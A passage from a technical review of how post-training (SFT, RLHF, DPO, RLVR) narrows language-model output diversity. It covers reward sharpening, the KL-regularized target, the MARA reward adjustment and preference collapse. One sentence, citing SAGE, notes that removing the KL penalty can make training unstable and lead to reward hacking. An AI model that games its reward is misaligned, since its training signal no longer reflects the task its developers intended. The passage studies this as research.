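In the Think lineage, nearly all the loss came from SFT, before any preference or reward training. This SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT stage started from the already narrowed Think SFT model but used a wider range of sources, and average diversity rose from 38% to 62% of the base level. SFT therefore reduced diversity with one dataset and increased it with another.

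The size of the loss also depended on the task. Sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 different ones by the Vendi score, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, Think lost 78% of its diversity. On grade-school maths, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in the RL stage alone, although the average loss of diversity in that stage across all tasks was 5%.

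RL-Zero stayed diverse partly because its behaviour changed little. On grade-school maths, its versions got 50–61% of first attempts right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language-model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero therefore does not show that reinforcement learning could make gains as large as Think's and still keep 93% of the diversity.

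*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured diversity across another sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR by how surprising each new response is, given the earlier ones. Diversity fell at all three stages on two sets of prompts, and all three drops were significant in preregistered tests. The responses were matched for length, so longer answers do not explain the drops. Since diversity fell during RLVR here but rose slightly in Think's RL stage, the effect of RLVR seems to depend on the model it is applied to.

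Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, held the training goal fixed and varied the method. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

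All three methods made the trained side dominant. Under SFT, the models chose it on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This was largely the intended result, but the preference also spread to questions about work and family, which the training set left out, and to answers in the models' own words. As training continued, the models also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposite side. In most of these failures, the model also could not identify which answer matched the requested value. Further training on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability to follow such instructions, but the models mostly still favored the trained side by default.

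Weaker regularisation towards the starting model made this loss worse in both RLHF and DPO, as one would expect from a KL penalty. Kirk and colleagues saw the opposite, but the two studies measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

Language models can therefore lose diversity without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Comparing a frozen reward model to a GAN discriminator can explain only the loss that comes after SFT. In Olmo 3, that loss is close to zero for Think and 28 of 66 percentage points for Instruct, and even Instruct's training after SFT used preference pairs and checked answers rather than a learned reward model. Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence that training with a reward model itself reduces diversity, because their RLHF model started from the SFT model and ended up less diverse.

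### The training data as a cause

SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the tuning data to the model, which heavily penalises the model for giving very low probability to outputs that appear in the data. SFT can still reduce the model's diversity, because the tuning data may be much less varied than the pretraining text, and the model loses more variety as it fits such data more closely.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters separately on sets of about 200,000 short synthetic stories, with topics spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 values. The variety of topics in the model's stories rose and fell with the variety in its tuning data. In a separate experiment on general instruction data, models that fitted the data better wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

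In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. This may be because a larger model can fit a narrow dataset more closely. However, the tuned models are public releases that went through more than SFT, so this comparison does not show which stage caused the difference.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes the loss to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned before. But SFT does not always narrow outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the similarity between a model's outputs with a target level and found that outputs were too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target in both cases.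 This agrees with the story experiment, in which the diversity of the outputs followed that of the data.

The annotations paper also proposes a remedy. It treats writing as two steps, a choice of content z and a choice of words y:

P(y) = Σ R(z)·Q(y | z), summed over z.

R is the distribution of content, such as topics, places and characters, and Q is the distribution of texts for given content. Post-training is supposed to improve Q, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also replaces the broad R from pretraining with the narrower R of the tuning data.

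To keep R broad, the researchers put short tags describing the content before passages of the pretraining text. During SFT, each example had a prompt, tags and a response, but the loss left out the tags. The model therefore learned how to write a response for given tags without learning to favour the tags in the tuning data. When it answers a new prompt, it generates tags first and then a response that fits them. The average entropy of eight story attributes, such as location and genre, was:

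| Parameters | Base model | Standard SFT | SFT with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

The method closed 73%, 56% and 85% of the diversity gap between standard SFT and the base model, from the smallest model to the largest. Benchmark accuracy stayed close to that of standard SFT. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model skipped the tags and answered directly, its entropy fell to 7.01, so most of the gain depends on choosing the content explicitly. The method also requires tags during pretraining. Adding them only during SFT gave little improvement, so developers cannot use the method to repair an existing model without more pretraining.

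Preference data can also be narrow if annotators favour familiar text. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling in 2025, argued that annotators do, and called this tendency "typicality bias". *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes their finding that annotators tend to choose the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct.

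Suppose two jokes are equally good, but annotators choose the more familiar one 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an accurate reward model scores the familiar joke 1.1 points higher. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this gap, because annotators do choose the familiar joke more often. RLHF then makes the familiar joke more likely relative to the other, by an amount that depends on β.

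Typicality bias can explain why preference training, whether by RLHF or DPO, favours conventional answers. It might also have affected text-davinci-002, since SFT on highly rated samples can teach a model the raters' preferences. It does not explain the loss of diversity in Think's SFT stage, where the narrowness came from the two models that wrote the examples.

### Similar answers from different models

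Models that share data, or annotators with similar tastes, should also give answers that resemble one another's. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and drew 50 responses per request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their advertisements for a phone case.

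These figures are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection had similarities of only 0.1–0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses that expressed different ideas to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so part of the similarity comes from having the same subject and format. This doesn't explain all of it, since the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

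Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, rivers and weavers, but the newer responses had one dominant comparison and many rare ones. Much of this variety came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the example overstates the general problem.

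*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared models' answers with human answers to the same requests, which neither earlier study did. In every language tested, the models' answers were more alike than the human ones. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so switching models adds more variety than sampling one model again.

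A GAN that cycles between modes can stop on any of them, so there is no particular reason to expect two separately trained GANs to stop on the same one. Rivers are popular among language models from different companies, which suggests that the models share something, such as pretraining text, synthetic data or annotators' tastes. Jiang and colleagues could not separate these causes because the companies do not publish enough about their training. Similarity between finished models also does not show how much of that similarity existed before post-training.

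### Removed errors and recoverable variety

Some of the measured loss of diversity comes from models giving fewer wrong answers, rather than a narrower range of correct ones. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on instructions with checkable requirements, 57–64% on maths, 38% on one set of programming problems (MBPP) and under 10% on another (HumanEval). Removing errors therefore explains most of the loss on the programming problems but little of it on the instruction task.

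In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured "effective semantic diversity", the variety among outputs that meet a quality standard. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, sampled 32 programs for each and ran them on test inputs. A program was valid if it ran without errors and always returned a result, and two programs were equivalent if they gave the same results on every test. Models trained on preferences, by DPO or reinforcement learning, scored higher than base models, and those trained by reinforcement learning also scored higher than SFT models. In creative writing, where a language model judged quality and similarity, preference-trained models scored higher than both base and SFT models.

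The higher scores come from producing more good outputs. If a base model writes 3 valid programs out of 32, all different, a user gets 3 useful programs, while a tuned model that writes 28 valid programs, half of them duplicates, gives the user 14. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates from preference-trained models than from SFT models. Their pairwise score also counts a valid program and a broken one as different, so it partly measures how often a model succeeds. Their results show that a tuned model can be more useful to someone who wants many good outputs, even though those outputs are more alike.

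Prompting can also recover some variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. The user then samples one joke according to those probabilities. Because the model writes the jokes together, it can avoid repeating the earlier ones.

Verbalized Sampling may help mainly because it asks for several answers at once, and the stated probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers, on simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 78% of the possible answers with Verbalized Sampling and 93% with the plain request. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 89% and 92%, respectively.

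Changes to the sampling settings have been less successful. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, which discards unlikely tokens using a cutoff based on the model's confidence. At temperature 2, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The researchers concluded that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, and showed that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity.

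Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at inference time cannot solve the problem alone, but their test was narrow. They stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, which did not restore diversity. The annotations paper has stronger evidence that inference-time changes are limited. Asking instruction-tuned models for several varied stories in one context raised diversity, but not to the base model's level.

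The tuned model still had the variety that prompting recovers, even if it rarely produced it in response to ordinary prompts. This matters for adversarial refresh because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples. Retraining the reward model could raise the probability of a rare joke that still appears during training, but it could not directly restore one that never appears.

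## Does the RLHF objective itself ask for narrow outputs?

The solution of a GAN's game has all the diversity of the data. RLHF also has an exact solution, but it need not be diverse. If the best policy under the RLHF objective is narrow, the diversity loss that Kirk and colleagues measured after SFT may mean that training worked as specified.

### The target distribution

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The RLHF objective is then

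J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].

The product π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) does not generally sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a probability distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

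Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The objective therefore has one maximiser, π*, called the target distribution. For this reason, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as distribution matching. A GAN's target is the data, whereas in RLHF the developer builds the target from a reference model, a reward and β.

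Z cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

This ratio shows how diverse the target is. It equals the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in reward.

### Reward sharpening

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The target depends on β as follows:

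| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Entropy (bits) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Target, β = 0.01 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.10 |

At β = 0.01, the target loses almost all its variety and gains 0.09 points of average reward. A policy that always gives answer 2 has a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), or about 1.2, from the reference model. At β = 0.01 the penalty for this divergence is 0.012 points, much less than the gain in reward. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 0.12 points, more than the gain, and the target keeps some of the other answers.

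This effect, reward sharpening, turns small reward gaps into large probability ratios when β is small. Only the ratio r/β matters, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that value, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, developers now mostly use a small fixed β, and many RLVR recipes have no KL term.

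The Bradley–Terry model translates these gaps into human choices. If a fraction p of annotators prefers a to b, an accurate reward model scores a higher by log(p/(1 − p)), and the target multiplies the reference model's odds by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

In the earlier example of two equally good jokes, 75% of annotators chose the more familiar one, so the odds were 3 to 1. With β = 0.05, as in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, and no rescaling of the rewards, the multiplier is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Even a 51% majority gives a multiplier of 2.2 at β = 0.05 and 55 at β = 0.01. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the same 51% majority to show that without any penalty, the best policy gives only the majority's answer.

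Real policies do not become billions of times likelier to tell one joke than another, because training stops before they reach the target. Early stopping therefore limits the loss of diversity. The formula shows the direction in which training pushes the policy but gives little information about how far the policy moves.

### When the rewards are equal

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity loss is "a natural consequence of correctly solving the RL problem". They call a target multimodal if every high-reward output has a high probability, and they argue that common settings rule this out. For example, reward sharpening prevents the target from being multimodal when rewards differ and β is small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the conference version of the paper, adds that the result holds whichever algorithm optimises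 the policy.

Their argument also covers RLVR, in which all correct answers usually get the same reward. The exponential factor is then 1, and

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)

for any two correct answers, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 0.3% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. As β falls, the target approaches 99% for the common method and 1% for the rare one. Lowering β further removes wrong answers but never helps the rare method catch up.

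If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, one value of β can make two outputs equally likely:

β = (r(b) − r(a)) / (log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b)).

Here b has the higher reward and a has the higher reference probability. The target gives more probability to a than to b when β is above this value, and less when β is below it. For answers 1 and 2 in the table, the crossover is at about 0.2. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. Two of its modes had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gave the lower-reward mode a higher probability. The formula predicted a crossover at 0.132, and the trained policy did switch modes between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

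The crossover also means that a smaller β can increase diversity. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer one has a reward 0.1 higher. As β decreases, the target's entropy rises from 0.47 bits at very large β to 1 bit at β = 0.046, then falls towards zero. Something similar might explain why Kirk and colleagues found less diversity per prompt with a larger β, although they did not test this.

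The argument from equal rewards is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When correct answers receive equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's imbalances among them but does not add to them. The target therefore cannot explain why a model trained this way would lose variety among its correct answers.

Nor can it explain the drop in pass@k that Yue and colleagues observed at large k. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the target solves it with probability

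p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is higher than p for every problem that the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so pass@k under the target is at least as high as under the reference model for every k. (Without a KL penalty, any policy that is always right is optimal.) If a trained model does worse than the reference model at large k, either training did not reach the target or what the model learned did not carry over to the test problems.

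According to *SAGE* (2026), attempts to restore diversity in RLVR by weakening or removing the KL penalty can improve pass@k, but they often make training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or a lower pass@1. The pass@k improvement is consistent with the formula. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the target solves it 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1, though the mix of correct solutions stays the same.

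An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also shows a loss of diversity that the target cannot fully explain. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave both answers a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The target also favours 1, so it does not explain the runs that settled on 2. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the loss of diversity to the reverse KL divergence that training minimises to approach the target.

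### Changing the rewards to flatten the target

If the objective defines a narrow target, developers can change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards until all good outputs have the same target probability. For each batch of sampled responses, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ, and call every response with a reward of at least τ good. For a checking program, τ can be a fixed number. For a reward model, it can be a high percentile of the rewards in the batch.
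2. Among the good responses, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). Leave the other rewards unchanged.
4. Update the policy as usual with the new rewards.

A good response that is rare under the reference model gets a larger bonus, just enough to offset its lower probability. Substituting the new reward into the target formula cancels the response's own reference probability, so every good response gets the same weight, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β).

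In the three-answer example with τ = 1.0, answers 1 and 2 are good and answer 1 is the anchor. At β = 0.1, MARA lowers answer 2's reward from 1.1 to 1.0 + 0.1·log(0.5/0.3), or about 1.05. The new target is about (0.47, 0.47, 0.07). At β = 0.01, the ordinary target gave answer 2 almost all the probability, but the new one splits it evenly between answers 1 and 2. This lowers the average original reward from 1.10 to 1.05, because MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold.

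On the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often while still learning the correct format. For a harder test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with a reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard algorithms that judge each response relative to others for the same prompt. They then drew ten responses to each of a set of open-ended test prompts:

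| Training | Reward in training | Reward from a second model | Wording diversity (EAD) | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

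MARA increased variety in wording and scored well with a reward model it had not trained on, but it did not recover the embedding diversity that reinforcement learning had removed. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version's gain is clearly larger than the noise. Ordinary training had hardly reduced this number, so there was little to recover.

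MARA increases variety in wording more than in meaning, probably because its formula equalises the probabilities of individual texts. If one good joke has 1,000 good phrasings and another has 10, the first joke gets 100 times as much probability in total. Making each joke equally likely would require a way to recognise that two texts tell the same joke, and MARA is designed to work without any outside measure of similarity.

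GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing drug molecules. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules, and they counted how many different molecules scored above each of two thresholds. In the main comparison, MARA raised the count at the lower threshold from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. At the higher threshold, it raised the count from 1,614 to 1,796 and from 1,098 to 1,235.

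The gains are 4–12%, and some are smaller than the variation between runs. They also depend on sigma, which weights the reward against the original model. At one of the three sigma values tested, plain REINVENT found more molecules in three of the four comparisons. Measures of structural variety hardly changed. MARA seems to make the search somewhat more efficient here without widening the range of chemistry it covers.

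### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

Many researchers describe the KL penalty as protection against mode collapse. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image generators, states that the penalty limits how much entropy reward maximisation removes. The paper uses β = 0.01 for text-to-image generation and 0.02 for image editing.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make a stronger claim in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train a generator to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and a reward model to detect them, with a KL penalty on both. They derive the same target distribution as above and observe that exp(r/β) is always positive, so if the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability (full support), the target does too. They conclude, in a corollary titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", that the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support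 distribution.

The mathematics is correct, but full support is a very weak form of diversity. At β = 0.01, the target in the three-answer example has full support, but answer 1 has a probability of about 1 in 13,000 and answer 3 about 1 in 700 million. A user who drew 100 answers would have a 99% chance of getting answer 2 every time. Language models normally compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which never outputs zero, so even text-davinci-002 had full support when it repeated the same reply about bugs.

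A stronger guarantee comes from the range of the rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z is at most exp(R/β), and every output satisfies

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y)·exp(−R/β).

With R = 1 and β = 1, every output keeps at least 37% of its reference probability. That minimum falls to 1/22,000 at β = 0.1 and to about 1/10⁴³ at β = 0.01. The penalty therefore protects diversity well only if β is comparable to the reward gaps between the outputs worth keeping. Juneja and colleagues also note that the solution concentrates near the highest-scoring actions as the penalty's coefficient goes to zero.

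### Preference collapse

The KL penalty can also reduce diversity by preserving the reference model's imbalances. Xiao and colleagues start from a different standard: if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the policy should suggest apples 70% of the time. A policy that meets this standard for every set of answers is

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)), summed over all responses y′.

Preference matching means that a model's output probabilities match human preferences. Unlike the preference-matching target, the RLHF target divides the reward by β and includes the reference model's probability as an additional factor. Even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the RLHF target matches human preferences only if the reference model assigns all answers equal probability.

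Suppose 60% of people prefer answer a to answer b, but the reference model produces b 99 times as often as a. At β = 1, the target odds of a to b are 1.5 × 1/99, so the policy gives a only 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which an opinion is virtually absent from the policy's outputs because it was so rare in the reference model's. Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the same general family does not remove this bias.

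To see whether such extreme ratios occur, they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the two probabilities within each pair. Under the reference model, one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspected length was the cause. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one.

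That explanation weakens the evidence for preference collapse. A particular 200-word argument for tea may be far less probable than the sentence "I would suggest coffee", even if the model recommends tea half the time in many different texts. Whether an opinion disappears depends on the total probability of all the texts that express it, which Xiao and colleagues did not measure.

They then derived the penalty that would produce preference matching. Let R(π) be a term added to the reward that depends only on the response's own probability. At the maximum of Σ π·(r + R(π)), every response must satisfy

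r + R(π) + π·R′(π) = constant.

Preference matching requires r = log π + constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives

π·R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0,

and the solution is R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The terms with the constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect which policy is best. What remains is −log π, whose average is the entropy of the policy. The new objective is therefore the expected reward plus the entropy, with no reference model.

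In practice, removing the reference model made OPT-1.3B's text unreadable. Its perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token) rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the preference-matching formula gives each some probability. There are so many that together they get most of the probability, despite their low scores.

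Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy term only for responses that are likely enough under the reference model, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. They measured the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's preferences on pairs of responses. With β = 1, this conditional version reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

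Better matching did not clearly mean more diversity. The Llama model's reported entropy fell from 1.05 under ordinary RLHF to 0.79 under the conditional version, although the new objective rewards entropy. The average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The entropy figures are so small that they are probably per-token averages, in which case the longer responses could still be more varied overall.

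A general entropy bonus does not prevent reward sharpening either. If the bonus has coefficient η, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η))·exp(r(y)/(β + η)).

The bonus flattens the reference model's distribution and reduces the effect of the reward, but the target probability still grows exponentially with the reward. Preference matching is the case with β = 0 and η = 1. With a small η and no KL penalty, the target is as concentrated as before, but the reference model no longer affects it.

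### When a concentrated target is useful

Narrow outputs are desirable for questions with one right answer. A user who asks for 17 × 23 gains nothing from a policy that sometimes answers 381 instead of 391. Xiao and colleagues therefore want preference matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

Even there, matching may not give users what they want. If annotators mistakenly choose the worse of two answers 10% of the time, a matching policy gives it that often too. The problem grows with the number of answers. Suppose one answer is excellent, and 90% of people prefer it to each of 1,000 mediocre ones. The matching policy gives the excellent answer a weight of 9 and each of the others a weight of 1, so users see the excellent answer only 0.9% of the time.

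A person who asks once for a dinner recipe may be happiest with the top-scoring one. MARA's equal weights are better for people who need many good outputs, such as someone collecting ideas for a story or a chemist who expects most candidate molecules to fail in the laboratory. Equal weights are also better across many users, because without them a million people may get the same joke, even if each of them likes it.

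A concentrated target is also reliable only if the reward differences behind it are accurate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of annotators prefer one answer, and an error in the reward model could easily be that large. At β = 0.01, this gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 22,000, even if the gap is an error.

Developers usually set one β for all prompts, but the reward gaps between responses vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose a wrong calculation scores 5 points below the right one, while two jokes differ by 0.2. At β = 1, the target multiplies the odds against the wrong calculation by 148 and the odds against the lower-scoring joke by only 1.2. At β = 0.05, the multiplier for the joke rises to 55, and the joke becomes rare. A larger β can therefore suppress clear errors and keep both jokes, if the reward gaps are much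 larger for errors than for differences in taste and the reference model does not make the errors too often.

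## Does the reverse KL, or the way the policy is trained, cause the loss?

The reverse KL divergence appears in RLHF in two places. The penalty, β·KL(policy‖reference), helps define the target distribution. The objective equals a constant minus β·KL(policy‖target), so training the policy to increase the objective reduces the reverse KL between the policy and that target.

Replacing the penalty with another divergence changes the target, but replacing the distance between the policy and the target does not. Every divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the choice of distance matters only if the policy cannot represent the target or if training stops or gets stuck before reaching it.

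### The filtered model

With right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty, every policy that is always right earns the same reward. Dymetman shows that the penalty breaks this tie. As β falls towards zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on being correct:

p_filtered(y) = p_base(y)/A if y is correct, and 0 otherwise,

where A is the base model's chance of a correct answer. Anyone with a checking program can sample from the filtered model by drawing answers from the base model until one passes.

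Of all policies that are always right, the filtered model is the closest to the base model. For any such policy q,

KL(q‖base) = KL(q‖filtered) + log(1/A),

and the right-hand side is smallest when q is the filtered model.

A policy that reached the filtered model would lose the wrong answers and nothing else, so the limit itself is not a collapsed policy.

### Policies that cannot represent the target

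A language model writes one token at a time. To reproduce the filtered model, it would have to multiply the base model's probability for each possible next token by V(after)/V(before), where V is the base model's chance of finishing correctly, measured after and before that token is added. For a hard maths problem, this means computing how likely every half-finished solution is to succeed, which is much harder than outputting one memorised solution.

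Dymetman argues that this difference pushes policies towards a few correct answers when β is small, and illustrates the argument with five possible outputs. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are correct. The table shows the value of the objective, average reward minus β times the KL from the base model, for four policies:

| Policy | Probabilities | Correct | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
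|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.931 | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Near copy | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.886 | 0.917 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.968 |
| Single answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.770 | 0.931 | 0.977 |

The filtered model has the highest value in every column. If the policy can represent only the other three distributions, the best choice is the near copy at β = 0.1, the lopsided policy at 0.03, and the single answer at 0.01. When β is small, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

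Dymetman also trained a small policy that could not represent the filtered model. The policy wrote sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chose its last token based only on the middle one, so it could not directly match the first. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), which it could write by copying the previous token. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, the policy gave 97% to (0, 0, 0) alone.

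The policy's limits explain why it could not keep all nine sequences, but not why it kept only one. A policy that starts with 0, 1 or 2 in suitable proportions and then copies the previous token is always correct. It is also closer to the base model than a policy that writes only (0, 0, 0), so it scores higher on the objective at every β, but gradient training failed to find it.

The same failure occurred when Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, which allowed the policy to represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, the reward for accuracy dominates early training, and the policy settles on one correct answer before it can spread probability over others. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

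In this experiment, the restricted policy that minimises the forward KL from the filtered model covers the correct sequences much better than the one that minimises the reverse KL. However, it is right only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the base model, because it must also produce many wrong sequences to cover every correct one.

Large language models are far more flexible than this policy, and it is unclear how often their limits matter in practice. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model, but presents the push towards a few answers only as a qualitative prediction.

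### Frequent answers gain faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising average reward causes collapse even if the policy can represent any distribution. They analyse a policy with one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and training raises the average reward in infinitely small gradient steps. The logit of answer i then changes at the rate

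p_i·(r_i − r̄),

where p_i is the answer's current probability, r_i its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. The factor p_i is there because the policy samples common answers more often. If two answers are equally good, the more common one gains faster.

Suppose three answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two are right. The average reward is 0.8, so the logits of the two right answers rise at rates of 0.10 and 0.06. Solving the equations gives the following path, with time measured in multiples of the time needed to reach 99% accuracy:

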